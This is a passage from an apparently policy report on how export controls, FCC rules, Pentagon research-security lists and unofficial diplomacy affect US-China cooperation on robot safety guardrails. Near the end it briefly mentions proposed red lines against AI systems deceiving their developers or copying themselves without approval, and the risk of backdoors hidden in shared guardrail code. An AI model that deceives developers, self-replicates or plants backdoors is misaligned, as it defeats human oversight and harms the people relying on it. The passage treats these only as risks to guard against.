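China also keeps lists of named foreign recipients. In June 2026, the ministry barred exports of dual-use items to ten American entities, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names Teal Drones and Jaia Robotics among them. The National Defense Academy of Japan and Japan's space agency, both research bodies, are on a February 2026 list reproduced by ChemRadar, a regulatory news service. For these recipients, the new entries for legged robots will presumably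 amount to a ban.

### The American bar on new foreign robots

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controls which devices can enter the American market, not exports. Most equipment that contains a radio needs its authorization. On July 28, 2026, the commission added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk, so new models can no longer be authorized. The ban applies to robots from every foreign country, not just China, according to a fact sheet (FCC, 2026).

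*准入式贸易管控*, a briefing from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (蒋, 熊 and 叶, 2026), sets out the definition. The robot must move on the ground, operate at some distance from a human and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kilograms), including any docking station. It must also have sensors, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software for functions such as navigation. The definition covers humanoids and robot dogs, and probably many robot vacuum cleaners. It excludes fixed industrial arms, medical devices and connected cars, and drones are listed separately.

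A robot made in the United States can still count as "foreign-produced." The definition comes from the Buy American rules for government purchases, according to Thompson Hine (2026), an American law firm. To count as domestic, a robot generally has to be made in the United States, with American parts making up more than 65 percent of the cost of its components. The share rises to 75 percent in 2029. If a company in Ohio builds a robot dog from $10,000 worth of parts today, more than $6,500 worth must be American for the dog to count as domestic. The Buy American rules waive the cost test for ordinary commercial products, but 蒋 and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the FCC will do the same. If it does, the Ohio company could use mostly Chinese parts and the dog would still be domestic.

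Models that already have an authorization can stay on the market, and owners may keep using their robots, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. Until January 1, 2029, a waiver also lets manufacturers update the software of authorized models to fix security flaws or otherwise reduce harm to consumers. A manufacturer could probably use it to add a software guardrail to a robot dog it has already sold. The waiver does not cover fixes that require hardware changes, such as a new circuit board.

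The Department of War can exempt a robot or a class of robots. Applicants must disclose their owners and suppliers and present a plan, with funding and deadlines, to move production to the United States. 蒋 and colleagues conclude that the process is closer to a manufacturing commitment than a technical security review. They advise Chinese companies against applying unless they already have firm plans for an American factory.

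The FCC bar may affect researchers more than many export controls do. American developers rely heavily on Chinese robots for their embodied AI work, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026). The law firm Wiley warns in a legal alert, *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, of "major implications" for research institutions that import and test robots. Chinese analysts quoted in Ma's *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (2026) predict that American robotics research will slow, though they have an interest in saying so. Laboratories can still buy the older models, so the effect will depend on how quickly those become obsolete.

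From December 29, a new Chinese robot dog that can climb 30 centimeters will need both an export license to leave China and an authorization to go on sale in the United States. It normally cannot get the U.S. authorization.

### Europe and the Wassenaar Arrangement

European rules mostly follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states, including the United States but not China, agree on common control lists. Its robot entry covers the same few unusual machines as the American list. The EU has no deemed export rule for foreign students in European laboratories, but sending controlled technology out of the EU electronically is an export. Governments can also require licenses for unlisted items and technical help intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Member states disagree about what the EU's 1989 arms embargo on China covers.

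The Wassenaar list and EU law exempt technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they define as work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not mainly directed at a practical aim. The American exclusion depends instead on whether the researchers intend to publish. A study of how to stop one model of robot dog from scalding people would pass the American test if it were meant for open publication, but it might fail the European one until it was published. Announcement No. 63 does not define basic research.

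### Sharing a guardrail, item by item

Suppose a team has written a guardrail for a four-legged inspection robot that can climb 35 centimeters. The team wants to share the paper, the code, the training data, a robot tuned to run the guardrail, and a week of an engineer's time. It is either at an American university sharing with Beihang, or at Beihang sharing with an American university that is not on any Chinese list. The table gives the most likely treatment under each country's export rules, assuming the guardrail has no military design features.

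| Item | American university to Beihang | Beihang to American university |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | No license | Probably no license once published; unclear before |
| Code | No license if public or intended for publication; license if private | Unclear, and depends on how closely the code is tied to legged robots |
| Training data | Same as code | Unclear |
| Tuned robot | License | License |
| Week of help | No license for published methods; license for private know-how | Probably a license |

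The paper is clearly not subject to the American regulations, because they exclude fundamental research. The university could also send Beihang a draft if it intends to publish the final version and has not given a sponsor a veto over publication. China's Announcement No. 63 has no comparable exemption for published papers, though other parts of the country's export control system may exempt public information, and it would be strange for officials to require a license for an article that anyone can read. A draft that describes how a robot dog decides which tasks to refuse is riskier, because it could contain "task decision" technology.

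The American rules for the code depend on whether the team publishes it. If the team posts it on a public website, Beihang can download it like anyone else. Emailing unpublished code to a colleague at Beihang requires a license because the university is on the Entity List. The same email to most other Chinese universities would not need one.

The Chinese rules classify code by its purpose, and a guardrail is not obviously an operating system, a simulator, a platform or a training system. If the team builds it into a legged robot's operating system, it might count as part of that system. Even as a separate program, it could reveal controlled technology to someone who reads the code. The team could more easily argue that it had not "specially designed" the software for legged robots if the same guardrail also ran on wheeled robots and fixed arms. RoboSafe's developers could make this argument,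 since they tested it in a household simulator and on a small robot arm.

The training data might consist of camera images, joint positions and notes on which actions were dangerous. A public dataset raises no export problem under the American rules. If a company supplied some of the recordings in confidence, the team could not release them as its own fundamental research. Footage of identifiable people may also fall under separate American limits on sending personal data to China. Announcement No. 63 covers systems that collect data and train models but does not list the data they produce. But the Export Control Law covers technical data related to a controlled item, so the Beihang team should probably ask the ministry before sending detailed recordings of how the robot moves and makes decisions.

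The robot is the easiest item to classify. Research exclusions do not cover hardware, so the American university would need a license to send any robot to Beihang, even a Chinese-made dog it had bought in the United States. The dog's ability to climb 35 centimeters is enough for China to require a license to export it to the American university. If the dog were a new model, the FCC's bar might also be a problem for the university. Replacing the dog with a finished humanoid would probably avoid China's hardware license requirement, but not the American restrictions.

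A week of help is the hardest to judge in advance, because nobody knows exactly what an engineer will say. The American engineer can teach the published method at Beihang, but if the engineer fixes a fault using a technique the laboratory keeps secret, the engineer's university may have exported technology to a listed organization. The risk remains if a Beihang researcher comes to the United States instead, because telling an employee something may count as telling the employer. A Beihang engineer who spent a week in Boston adapting the guardrail to a robot dog would probably discuss sensors, navigation and task decisions, all of which are on China's list, so the exemption for motion control would cover only part of the conversation.

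### Should safety research be exempt?

People who favor an exemption can point out that the uncertain cases are common. Publication already exempts the paper, but a paper is often not enough to check whether a guardrail works. The Hong Kong comparison, for example, left it unclear whether RoboSafe's poor results came from the guardrail or from the team's setup. A few days of help from the inventors might have settled this. Delaying such help makes hospitals and factories more likely to buy safety software with undiscovered faults.

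Vague rules can also stop legal work. In 2019, just after the US Commerce Department added the telecommunications company Huawei to its Entity List, the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. IEEE lifted the restriction within two weeks, after the department clarified the rules. Doctoral students are less able than a large association to get a quick answer from the government, so they are more likely to drop a project.

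Other rules already exempt protective work. In 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control technology for software that breaks into computers. Security researchers complained that the controls would make it harder to warn one another about flaws, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The FCC's waiver for software updates is a smaller precedent, since it lets manufacturers repair robots that the commission now considers too risky to authorize.

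The case against an exemption is that "safety" is too broad a category. It could cover reliability research that lets an army do the same job with fewer drones. Exporters would also have a reason to relabel their products. For example, a company could describe navigation software that finds a path through rubble as collision avoidance. Licensing officials would then have to judge the purpose of each project, which is much harder than checking a robot's weight or top speed.

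Hands-on technical help may be the most dangerous thing to exempt from export controls. An engineer who spends a week making a safety guardrail work on a Beihang robot also teaches the hosts how to integrate sensors, speed up a model and diagnose failures. The hosts can apply those skills to a military robot whether or not it uses the guardrail.

These objections are strong against exempting everything called safety, but weaker against exempting specific activities. Governments could exempt fault reports, the code needed to reproduce a published test and repairs that stop a robot from hurting bystanders, while keeping controls on sensors, navigation and hardware. Officials would judge what the team hands over, which they can inspect, rather than its aims. An army could still gain something from a fault report, but most of this information would become public anyway if the researchers were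 free to publish it.

With a one-sentence change, China could usefully extend its basic research exemption from motion control to task decisions and human-robot interaction, where most guardrail research belongs. The United States has less need to change its rules for papers and public code than to state in advance which kinds of unpublished safety testing a university may discuss with an institution on the Entity List, such as Beihang. At present, the legally safest course for an American team is to publish everything before talking to Beihang. That is a poor way to handle a fault that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it.

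## Rules on academic collaboration

Export controls concern what a laboratory hands over, while research security rules concern whom it works with. An American professor can legally publish a paper with a colleague at Beihang and still have trouble getting the next grant because of it. The main American rule rests on the Section 1286 list, which names foreign research institutions that the defense department considers a risk to the research it funds. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.)

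### From 31 entries to 130

The list takes its name from a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. The Department of Defense's *FY22 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* (2023) was the first published version. It had 31 entries, counting the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and its institutes as one. The entries included all of the Seven Sons and the National University of Defense Technology.

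The 2023 version of the list already included civilian universities such as Sun Yat-sen University, Sichuan University and Tianjin University, none of which belongs to the armed forces or to the Seven Sons. Kharon wrongly dates the first civilian universities on the list to 2025, but is right that the list generally expanded from defense institutions to dozens of military academies and defense laboratories, and then to civilian universities.

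The Department of War's current list, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, dates from July 23, 2026, despite the year in its title. It has 130 entries, of which 88 are in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). The University of Southern California's compliance page, *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List*, counts 27 new entries, of which 14 are Chinese, seven Russian and six Iranian. Three of the new Chinese entries, Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University, are among the country's best-known civilian universities.

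The department gives no reasons for individual entries, but Kharon found military links at all three. A laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's materials school worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles. Fudan's microelectronics school lists military-civil fusion as a guiding goal, and the university cooperates with a chip company whose downstream customers include the Chinese armed forces. These links give American funders serious reason to be careful about work on missile materials and chips at those universities. The listing also applies to the Fudan researchers who survey robot safety, although they have nothing to do with these links.

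### What the funding ban covers

Congress first attached a funding ban to the list in Section 238 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, according to *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024), a summary by the Association of American Universities. Section 215 of the act for fiscal 2026 (Public Law 119-60) extended the ban for a year. The department may not give a university a grant or contract specifically for joint fundamental research with an institution on the current list. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for a single grant if doing so serves national security.

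The Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), issued in March, goes further than the law requires. It extends the ban to partners on 12 other government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Pentagon's own list of Chinese military companies, and forbids the use of equipment from anyone on them. Unitree is on the military companies list, so a university team can no longer use a Unitree robot dog in fundamental research that the Pentagon pays for. The equipment rule applies project by project, as Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* explains, so the same laboratory may keep the dog for other work.

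The ban covers only defense funding. It does not outlaw work with Beihang or apply to grants from the National Science Foundation or a charity. Even a professor with Department of War funding may work with Beihang on a separate project, because the department counts a collaboration as prohibited only if it is part of the research described in the proposal.

If a lead researcher has published in the past five years with someone from a listed institution, the department requires "mitigation" before it funds a new proposal. Officials decide case by case what mitigation involves, and they are not supposed to reject a proposal because of co-authorship alone.

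Officials consider whether an institution is on a list when they review the proposal, not whether it was listed when the paper came out. The Fudan-led survey, *Safety in Embodied AI*, appeared in May 2026, two months before the department listed Fudan. Its three American co-authors broke no rule, and neither did researchers who had earlier written papers with colleagues at other listed universities without Pentagon money for the work. But any of the three who leads a proposal for Pentagon funding in the next few years can expect questions about the survey. Michigan State University also warns its staff about former students who take jobs at listed institutions before a joint paper comes out. If the paper names the new employer as the student's affiliation, instead of the university where the work took place, the professor will need mitigation.

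Suppose the Pennsylvania researchers who developed RoboGuard, and who have received DARPA funding, want to learn why Beihang's RoboSafe blocked so many safe tasks in the Hong Kong comparison. The table shows how the funding rules would treat several ways of investigating this. Export controls would apply separately.

| Activity | With Pentagon research money | With other money |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side tests with Beihang researchers | Barred without a waiver | Allowed, but a joint paper would require mitigation in later Pentagon proposals |
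| Tests of Beihang's published code, with no contact | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Tests on a Unitree robot dog | Barred | Allowed |
| Joint tests with Peking University | Allowed, unless one of the other 12 lists names it | Allowed |

"Probably" in the second row reflects a small doubt about whether officials would regard downloaded software as "equipment".

Universities often tell their staff to be more careful than the rules demand. The University of Illinois advises "extreme caution" about both formal and informal collaborations, including visits, data sharing and exchanges of materials. This is understandable, since the department warns that working with anyone from a listed institution may hurt a researcher's chances of federal funding in general. That warning may well discourage young professors from even answering emails from Beihang.

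### The robot safety papers and the list

The institutions behind the Chinese robot safety papers are scattered across the list in a way that has little to do with the papers.

| Institution | Robot safety or related work | On the Section 1286 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang University | RoboSafe; co-authors of *IS-Bench* | Yes, since 2023 |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | Review of multi-agent embodied AI | Yes, since 2023 |
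| Fudan University | *Safety in Embodied AI* | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Shandong University | Ma and colleagues' work on robot failures | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | July 2026 survey; *Annie* | Unclear |
| CAEIT, the academy of the arms company CETC | July 2026 survey | No |
| Wuhan University | Count of attacks and defenses | No |
| Peking University | Co-authors of *Vision-Language-Action Safety* | No |

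By this list, the household hazard test with two Beihang authors is a riskier project to join than a survey with CAEIT, an arms company's academy. The list includes a research institute of the state aircraft maker AVIC, so CAEIT's corporate status does not explain its absence. The absence may be an oversight, and it probably makes little practical difference, because CAEIT's parent company, CETC, appears in the annex to a 2021 executive order on Chinese military companies, which is one of the other 12 lists. The department does not say in its matrix whether naming a parent also covers its institutes, but few universities would risk a Pentagon grant by assuming that it does not.

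Universities disagree about whether the list covers the whole Chinese Academy of Sciences. The 2023 version named only the academy's Shenyang Institute of Automation. The 2026 version has an entry for "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates", followed by ten institutes that do not include the Institute of Automation in Beijing. USC treats the change as the addition of four institutes, while the University of Illinois tells its researchers that the department has added the academy itself. *Annie*, which Texas and Georgia researchers wrote with the Beijing institute, would require mitigation only under the Illinois reading. The academy is so large that the question matters to many American scientists.

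The department sometimes lists a single unit rather than a whole university. At Huazhong University of Science and Technology, it lists a defense laboratory for multispectral image processing but not the university itself. At Tsinghua University, it lists only the Center for International Security and Strategy, which takes part in unofficial talks with American experts. The department had already listed Xidian's radar and antenna laboratories, but in July it added the whole university.

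A short list of laboratories, rather than whole universities, would spare researchers who have nothing to do with weapons. But it would be easier to evade, because a university can rename laboratories or move people and projects between them, and outsiders can seldom tell. The case for listing a whole university is strongest for Beihang, which answers to the ministry that oversees the arms industry, and weaker for Fudan, where the published evidence concerns one of its schools and a company.

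### The audit of 30 universities

On August 17, 2026, the department ordered 30 American universities to review their ties with institutions on the list and with organizations linked to "rebranded" Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-sponsored language and culture centers that most American campuses have closed. Each university had until August 31, according to the Department of War's release, to audit its academic, financial and research links, determine whether it had exposed sensitive research, and end "problematic" partnerships, or risk its eligibility for federal research money. Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* points out that losing grants from DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory could close entire research groups. DARPA and the Air Force laboratory also paid for much of the American work on guardrails and safety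 filters.

The release did not name the universities. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* published a list from an official that included MIT, Harvard, Berkeley and Johns Hopkins, but neither the official nor the department explained the choice. Berkeley and Johns Hopkins each had an author on the Fudan-led survey, though there is no sign that the department picked them for this reason. Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon, which built RoboGuard, were not on the list.

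The American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. Its vice president, Sarah Spreitzer, told the Associated Press that the council had helped to develop the first version of the list during Trump's first term, and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*). She also worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships older than the list. This was a practical concern for partnerships with Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong, which the department had listed less than four weeks before.

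In October the department announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the relationships it had identified. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", or about three per university, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Some of the relationships had not ended yet, and some of the actions were precautions that concerned institutions not on the list, so The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) overstates the result.

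The figure shows that the order changed what universities do, but it is poor evidence of danger, because the announcement did not separate student exchanges from joint laboratories or describe any stolen research. The department also praised seven universities for going beyond the minimum, which rewards them for cutting ties that the rules allow. In *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, the lawyers Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026) instead advise universities to classify the risk of each relationship and write down why they are keeping the safer ones.

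### Screening by topic instead of partner

Since 2024, Canada's federal research funders have refused grants for projects that aim to advance a sensitive technology if any of the researchers holds a post at, or receives money from, an organization on the Canadian list. Robotics and AI both count as sensitive areas. An engineer who designs guardrails therefore probably cannot work with a colleague at Beihang on a Canadian grant, though a historian can. Canada's list, unlike the Section 1286 list, includes CAEIT.

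Britain has no public blacklist of universities, but its Academic Technology Approval Scheme checks individuals. Postgraduate students and researchers from most countries outside Europe, apart from a few close allies, need clearance before working in certain fields, including many branches of engineering. The government can also block technology sales, and in 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a company in Beijing. Neither power is well suited to a survey of published papers, which may help explain how University College London researchers came to write one with CAEIT in 2026.

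The European Union has left most decisions about academic collaboration to its member states and their universities. In a non-binding 2024 recommendation, the Council of the EU asked them to weigh the topic, the partner and the likely use of the results, without naming any country. This approach is flexible, but two universities in the same city can reach opposite conclusions about the same Chinese laboratory.

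Australia's foreign minister can cancel a university's agreement with a foreign partner. In 2026 the minister ended a joint science college of the Australian National University and Shandong University on national security grounds. The college had opened in 2022 with 61 students and had room for 1,200. Times Higher Education reported that in late August it was unclear whether the students could finish their degrees. A cancellation like this stops undergraduate teaching as well as sensitive research, so it is no more selective than the American list.

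China puts more effort into controlling what leaves the country. Under rules from 2018, scientists must submit data from government-funded research to their own institution before giving it to a foreign journal that requires it. Institutions with secrecy credentials also check papers before publication. China does not seem to have published a counterpart to the Section 1286 list, but its export controls on data may still hinder an American who wants the recordings behind a Beihang experiment.

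Screening by topic would free most of a listed university's researchers from suspicion. But robotics and AI are on nearly every government's list of sensitive topics, so robot safety researchers would be among the last to benefit.

### Conferences and sanctions

Financial rules can also affect conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work. In March 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, issued a rule that would have excluded papers from institutions under a wide range of US sanctions. Chinese scientific societies protested, and the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for researchers to attend. The organizers soon apologized and narrowed the rule. They had linked to a government search tool that covers many more organizations than the law required them to exclude.

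The mistake was much like IEEE's over Huawei in 2019. The Section 1286 list restricts only what the Pentagon may fund, so it gives conferences no reason to do this.

Under US law, research agencies' policies on foreign talent recruitment programs may not forbid scholarly presentations and publications, according to the text on govinfo. This protection does not apply if a university on the Section 1286 list funds, organizes or manages the activity. The law therefore protects an American who presents a guardrail at a conference attended by Beihang researchers, but not at a workshop run by Beihang.

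### Evidence of misuse and of cost

The most quoted evidence for stricter rules comes from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. The committee found about 1,400 papers, published between June 2023 and June 2025, on Pentagon-funded research involving Chinese partners. In more than 700, the partners had ties to China's defense research and industrial base.

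The committee's count of papers shows a lot of contact, which makes it hard to argue that universities had the problem under control. But the count does not show how many of the papers contributed to a Chinese weapon, and it depends on how broadly the committee defined a defense tie. The Pentagon has promised to assess the damage in selected cases, which would be more useful than another count.

The best-documented transfer in robotics, from research funded by the US Army to Unitree's robot dogs, is a reason to take the risk seriously. But a ban on joint projects can do little by itself to prevent such transfers, because Unitree's engineers could learn from published designs without co-authoring the research.

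Evidence about the harm from lost collaboration is not much better. Philip Altbach, a scholar of higher education at Boston College, told Times Higher Education that the erosion of research ties damages both countries, and that links with China become more valuable as Chinese research improves. That is an informed opinion. The closest thing to a measurement comes from biomedicine. The economist Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied American scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating ties with China in 2018. Those with collaborators in China became less productive than similar scientists with collaborators elsewhere, and the gap was clearest in citations. But biomedical researchers often share samples and patients, while robotics researchers can more easily work separately using published code.

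The Hong Kong comparison suggests that the loss in robot safety is real but limited. The team found a serious weakness in RoboSafe without a coauthor from Beihang, although it could not rule out a problem with its own setup.

### A carve-out for safety work

Exempting safety research from the funding ban would have some benefits. American and Chinese developers build robots on the same few image encoders, so a fault that a Fudan student finds may also affect a robot in an Ohio hospital. Independent tests are also more convincing when a rival runs them.

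As with export controls, the term "safety" is too broad. A team proposing to study how a four-legged robot recovers from a slip could truthfully describe the work as protecting people on a staircase from a 50-kilogram machine, but the results would also help the robot carry a load across rubble. Limiting an exemption to work that the team promises to publish would not help, because the ban already applies only to research meant for publication.

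Here too, an exemption for a specific activity would be easier to enforce. It might cover joint tests of safety methods that are already public, on robots or simulators that both sides already have, with all results published. A rerun of the RoboSafe comparison would qualify, but the slipping study would not if it developed a new controller. The two teams would still learn skills from each other, but considerably fewer than in an ordinary joint project.

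Even so, there seems to be little reason for the Pentagon to pay for such tests. Its budget is meant to strengthen the American armed forces, and a listed university may pass on what it learns to the Chinese military. If a fault in a shared component threatened American military robots, the existing waiver would be enough.

A safety exception would fit better in the mitigation rule. The department could state that joint tests of published safety methods, if funded from other sources, will not count against a researcher who later applies for a Pentagon grant. This would cost the department nothing and send no money to Beihang, and it would remove the main reason for American roboticists to avoid work that the law allows. The exception should name the activity rather than the institutions, because the list changes from year to year and nobody can know in 2026 which co-author's institution will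 be on it in 2029.

Congress may close this route. According to the American Institute of Physics, it left two stricter proposals out of the act for fiscal 2026, including one that would have barred lead researchers on defense projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the current ban again. But an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would forbid using any federally funded research award to work with an institution on a government restricted list, or with anyone associated with it. Under that rule, a National Science Foundation grant could no longer pay for a joint test with Beihang, and any exception for safety testing would have to be written into the law.

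## Unofficial safety talks between rival states

Export and grant rules limit what American and Chinese engineers can do together, but they leave experts largely free to talk. In a track-two dialogue, experts from rival states meet without formally representing their governments. (Track-one talks are between officials.) Many participants are former officials, who know what their governments might accept and can still reach people in government.

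David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, described unofficial talks in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026). Participants explore ideas rather than policies, and officials can adopt the ideas they like and deny any connection with the others. Officials also rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies.

Participants in unofficial talks cannot make commitments for their governments, which helps keep the talks deniable. If the experts agreed that a drone that loses its radio link should fly home rather than continue its mission, they could publish the idea and brief their defense ministries, but neither air force would have to reprogram its drones.

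Such talks therefore mostly produce written definitions, essays and recommendations. One example is the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), which came out of four days of talks in Beijing on the digital economy, including AI, semiconductors and mobile networks.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue most closely related to armed robots began in October 2019, hosted by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the early rounds. By January 2025, the two teams had met 11 times and Colin Kahl, once the Pentagon's top policy official, was leading the American side (Xu, 2025). By June 2026, they had held 14 rounds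 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from CISS).

The teams have usually met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

The first three rounds concerned military systems that use AI. They covered which targets and data should be off limits for AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. These questions apply directly to armed drones and ground robots. For example, a rule against attacking hospitals is useful only if the machine can recognize a hospital, so engineers would have to turn the diplomats' list of off-limits targets into something a guardrail could check.

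The teams soon found that they lacked common definitions, and in August 2024 they published a glossary, as Brookings (2025) recounted at a public event. CISS counts three reports on terminology in all. Without shared definitions, two governments could both promise "human control" of drones and build very different weapons, because the term could mean that a person approves every shot or only that a person can call the drone back.

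In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have contributed to this agreement. Qi Haotian of Peking University, an essayist in the CISS collection, writes that track-two talks have had "tangible policy impact", but he gives no example. The United States, Britain and France had all made similar commitments in 2022, and the British and French governments were not part of the dialogue, so states could reach the principle without it.

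The 2024 agreement does not cover conventional weapons, so an armed drone that chose its own targets would not violate it. Even for nuclear weapons, its meaning is open to dispute. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Without such a ban, AI might sort warnings from radars and satellites before a president sees them, and the two sides would have to agree on whether the president was still in control.

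By 2026 the talks had shifted toward cyberattacks and biological weapons, the two dangers that Edelman and his colleague Ryan Hass emphasized on the podcast. Robots remain on the wider agenda, but the Chinese participants disagree about how far cooperation should go. Sun wants the two governments to build on principles they already share and not to rush into technical cooperation on military matters. Qi suggests eventual "limited and localized" sharing of methods for testing military AI. Neither proposes that defense laboratories exchange engineers or code.

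Nearly everything known about the dialogue comes from its hosts, who have an interest in showing that it is useful. Still, some of what they report is unflattering. Hass said that progress had been "very jagged" and that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing.

### A listed co-host

CISS is on the Section 1286 list that the Department of War published in July 2026. UC Irvine (2025) had already recorded its listing in a June 2025 update for researchers at the university. CISS does commissioned research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, so the Chinese government probably hears what American participants tell CISS. But track-two dialogues are meant to inform both governments.

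The listing bars the department from funding fundamental research that a university does with CISS. It does not forbid Americans from meeting the center's staff, and Brookings is not a university. The dialogue continued after the listing. Around the end of June 2026, a year after UC Irvine's notice, Edelman and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, discussed their joint work on stage at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

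The listing may nevertheless affect who attends. In a press release, the Department of War (2026) advised "strict caution" about collaborating or sharing data with anyone on the list. Political scientists can usually ignore this advice because few depend on Pentagon grants, but ignoring it is riskier for a robotics professor whose laboratory relies on DARPA funding. If the professor helped CISS write a glossary of robot safety terms, officials could treat it as a joint publication when they reviewed the professor's next grant proposal. The dialogue could therefore continue for years without the engineers needed to discuss safety filters or guardrails in detail.

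The center is Tsinghua's only entry on the list, so a Pentagon-funded team can work with the university's roboticists but not its security scholars.

### Scientists, presidents and summits

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including deceiving its developers and copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on ways to verify that states and companies keep to such limits.

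The statements do not address robots specifically. The red lines would apply to the AI model inside a robot as much as to a chatbot, but the forum's main concern is losing control of very advanced AI. The best-known participants come from universities rather than defense laboratories, and fewer of them could explain why a drone crossed a border than how a model might deceive its developers.

Official talks have been much rarer. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 with different ideas of the meeting's purpose, and Hass called the attempt "shambolic". In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Hass advised the two governments to settle the agenda before meeting, and expected cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to be near the top of it. Neither he nor Edelman mentioned robots or drones as a likely subject.

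The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) deal more directly with armed drones. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration that supported thorough testing and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not endorse it. The declaration may still influence European armies, but it gives American and Chinese laboratories no common standard.

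### Which areas of safety research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered the subject of such talks more systematically. They identified four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

- It could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
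- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets.
- It could give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then applied these criteria to four areas of research: verification (checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developers used), protocols (agreed procedures and definitions), infrastructure (shared computers and software), and evaluation (testing what a system can do and how safe it is). They judged cooperation to be easier in verification and protocols than in infrastructure and evaluation.

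Unofficial talks work well for protocols, because these mostly record what both sides already know, and for verification if the parties limit what an inspector can learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Similarly, an inspector might confirm that a robot had an approved emergency stop without seeing its maps or mission.

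All 22 authors come from institutions in North America and Europe, so Chinese officials might weigh the risks differently. The analysis also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, and it covers AI in general rather than robots specifically. The table applies the four criteria from the analysis to items that robot safety researchers might want to share.

| Item | Advances AI generally? | Helps a rival catch up? | Reveals secrets? | Allows sabotage? |
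|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Hardly | Slightly | Only if the tests resemble combat | Only if the rival gets access to real systems |
| Incident reports | No | Slightly | Yes, for military accidents | Yes, until someone repairs the fault |
| Safety filters | Hardly, since the theory is public | Yes, if tuned for a real machine | Yes, if tuned for a real machine | Possible, but short code is easier to check |
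| Guardrail code | Slightly | Yes, if it makes robots more dependable | Yes, if it contains military rules | Yes, through backdoors or known gaps |

Sharing a test of kitchen hazards is about as harmless as technical cooperation can be. Sharing a test of whether a drone can tell a tank from an inflatable decoy is riskier, because it would reveal which decoys are hard to recognize. Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluation as a harder area for cooperation than protocols, but for robots the difference between these two tests is probably larger than the difference between the two areas. They recognize that sensitivity varies within an area and suggest that rivals begin with subjects that are not sensitive.

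The easiest step on incidents is to agree on a definition. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common one that would let national reporting systems work together. Qi suggests a channel through which the two militaries could quickly clarify whether an apparent accident was really one. In the CISS collection, he lists what a first message might contain: when the event happened, which sector it affected, how confident the sender is about the cause, any sign of forged signals, and what the sender has done to contain it.

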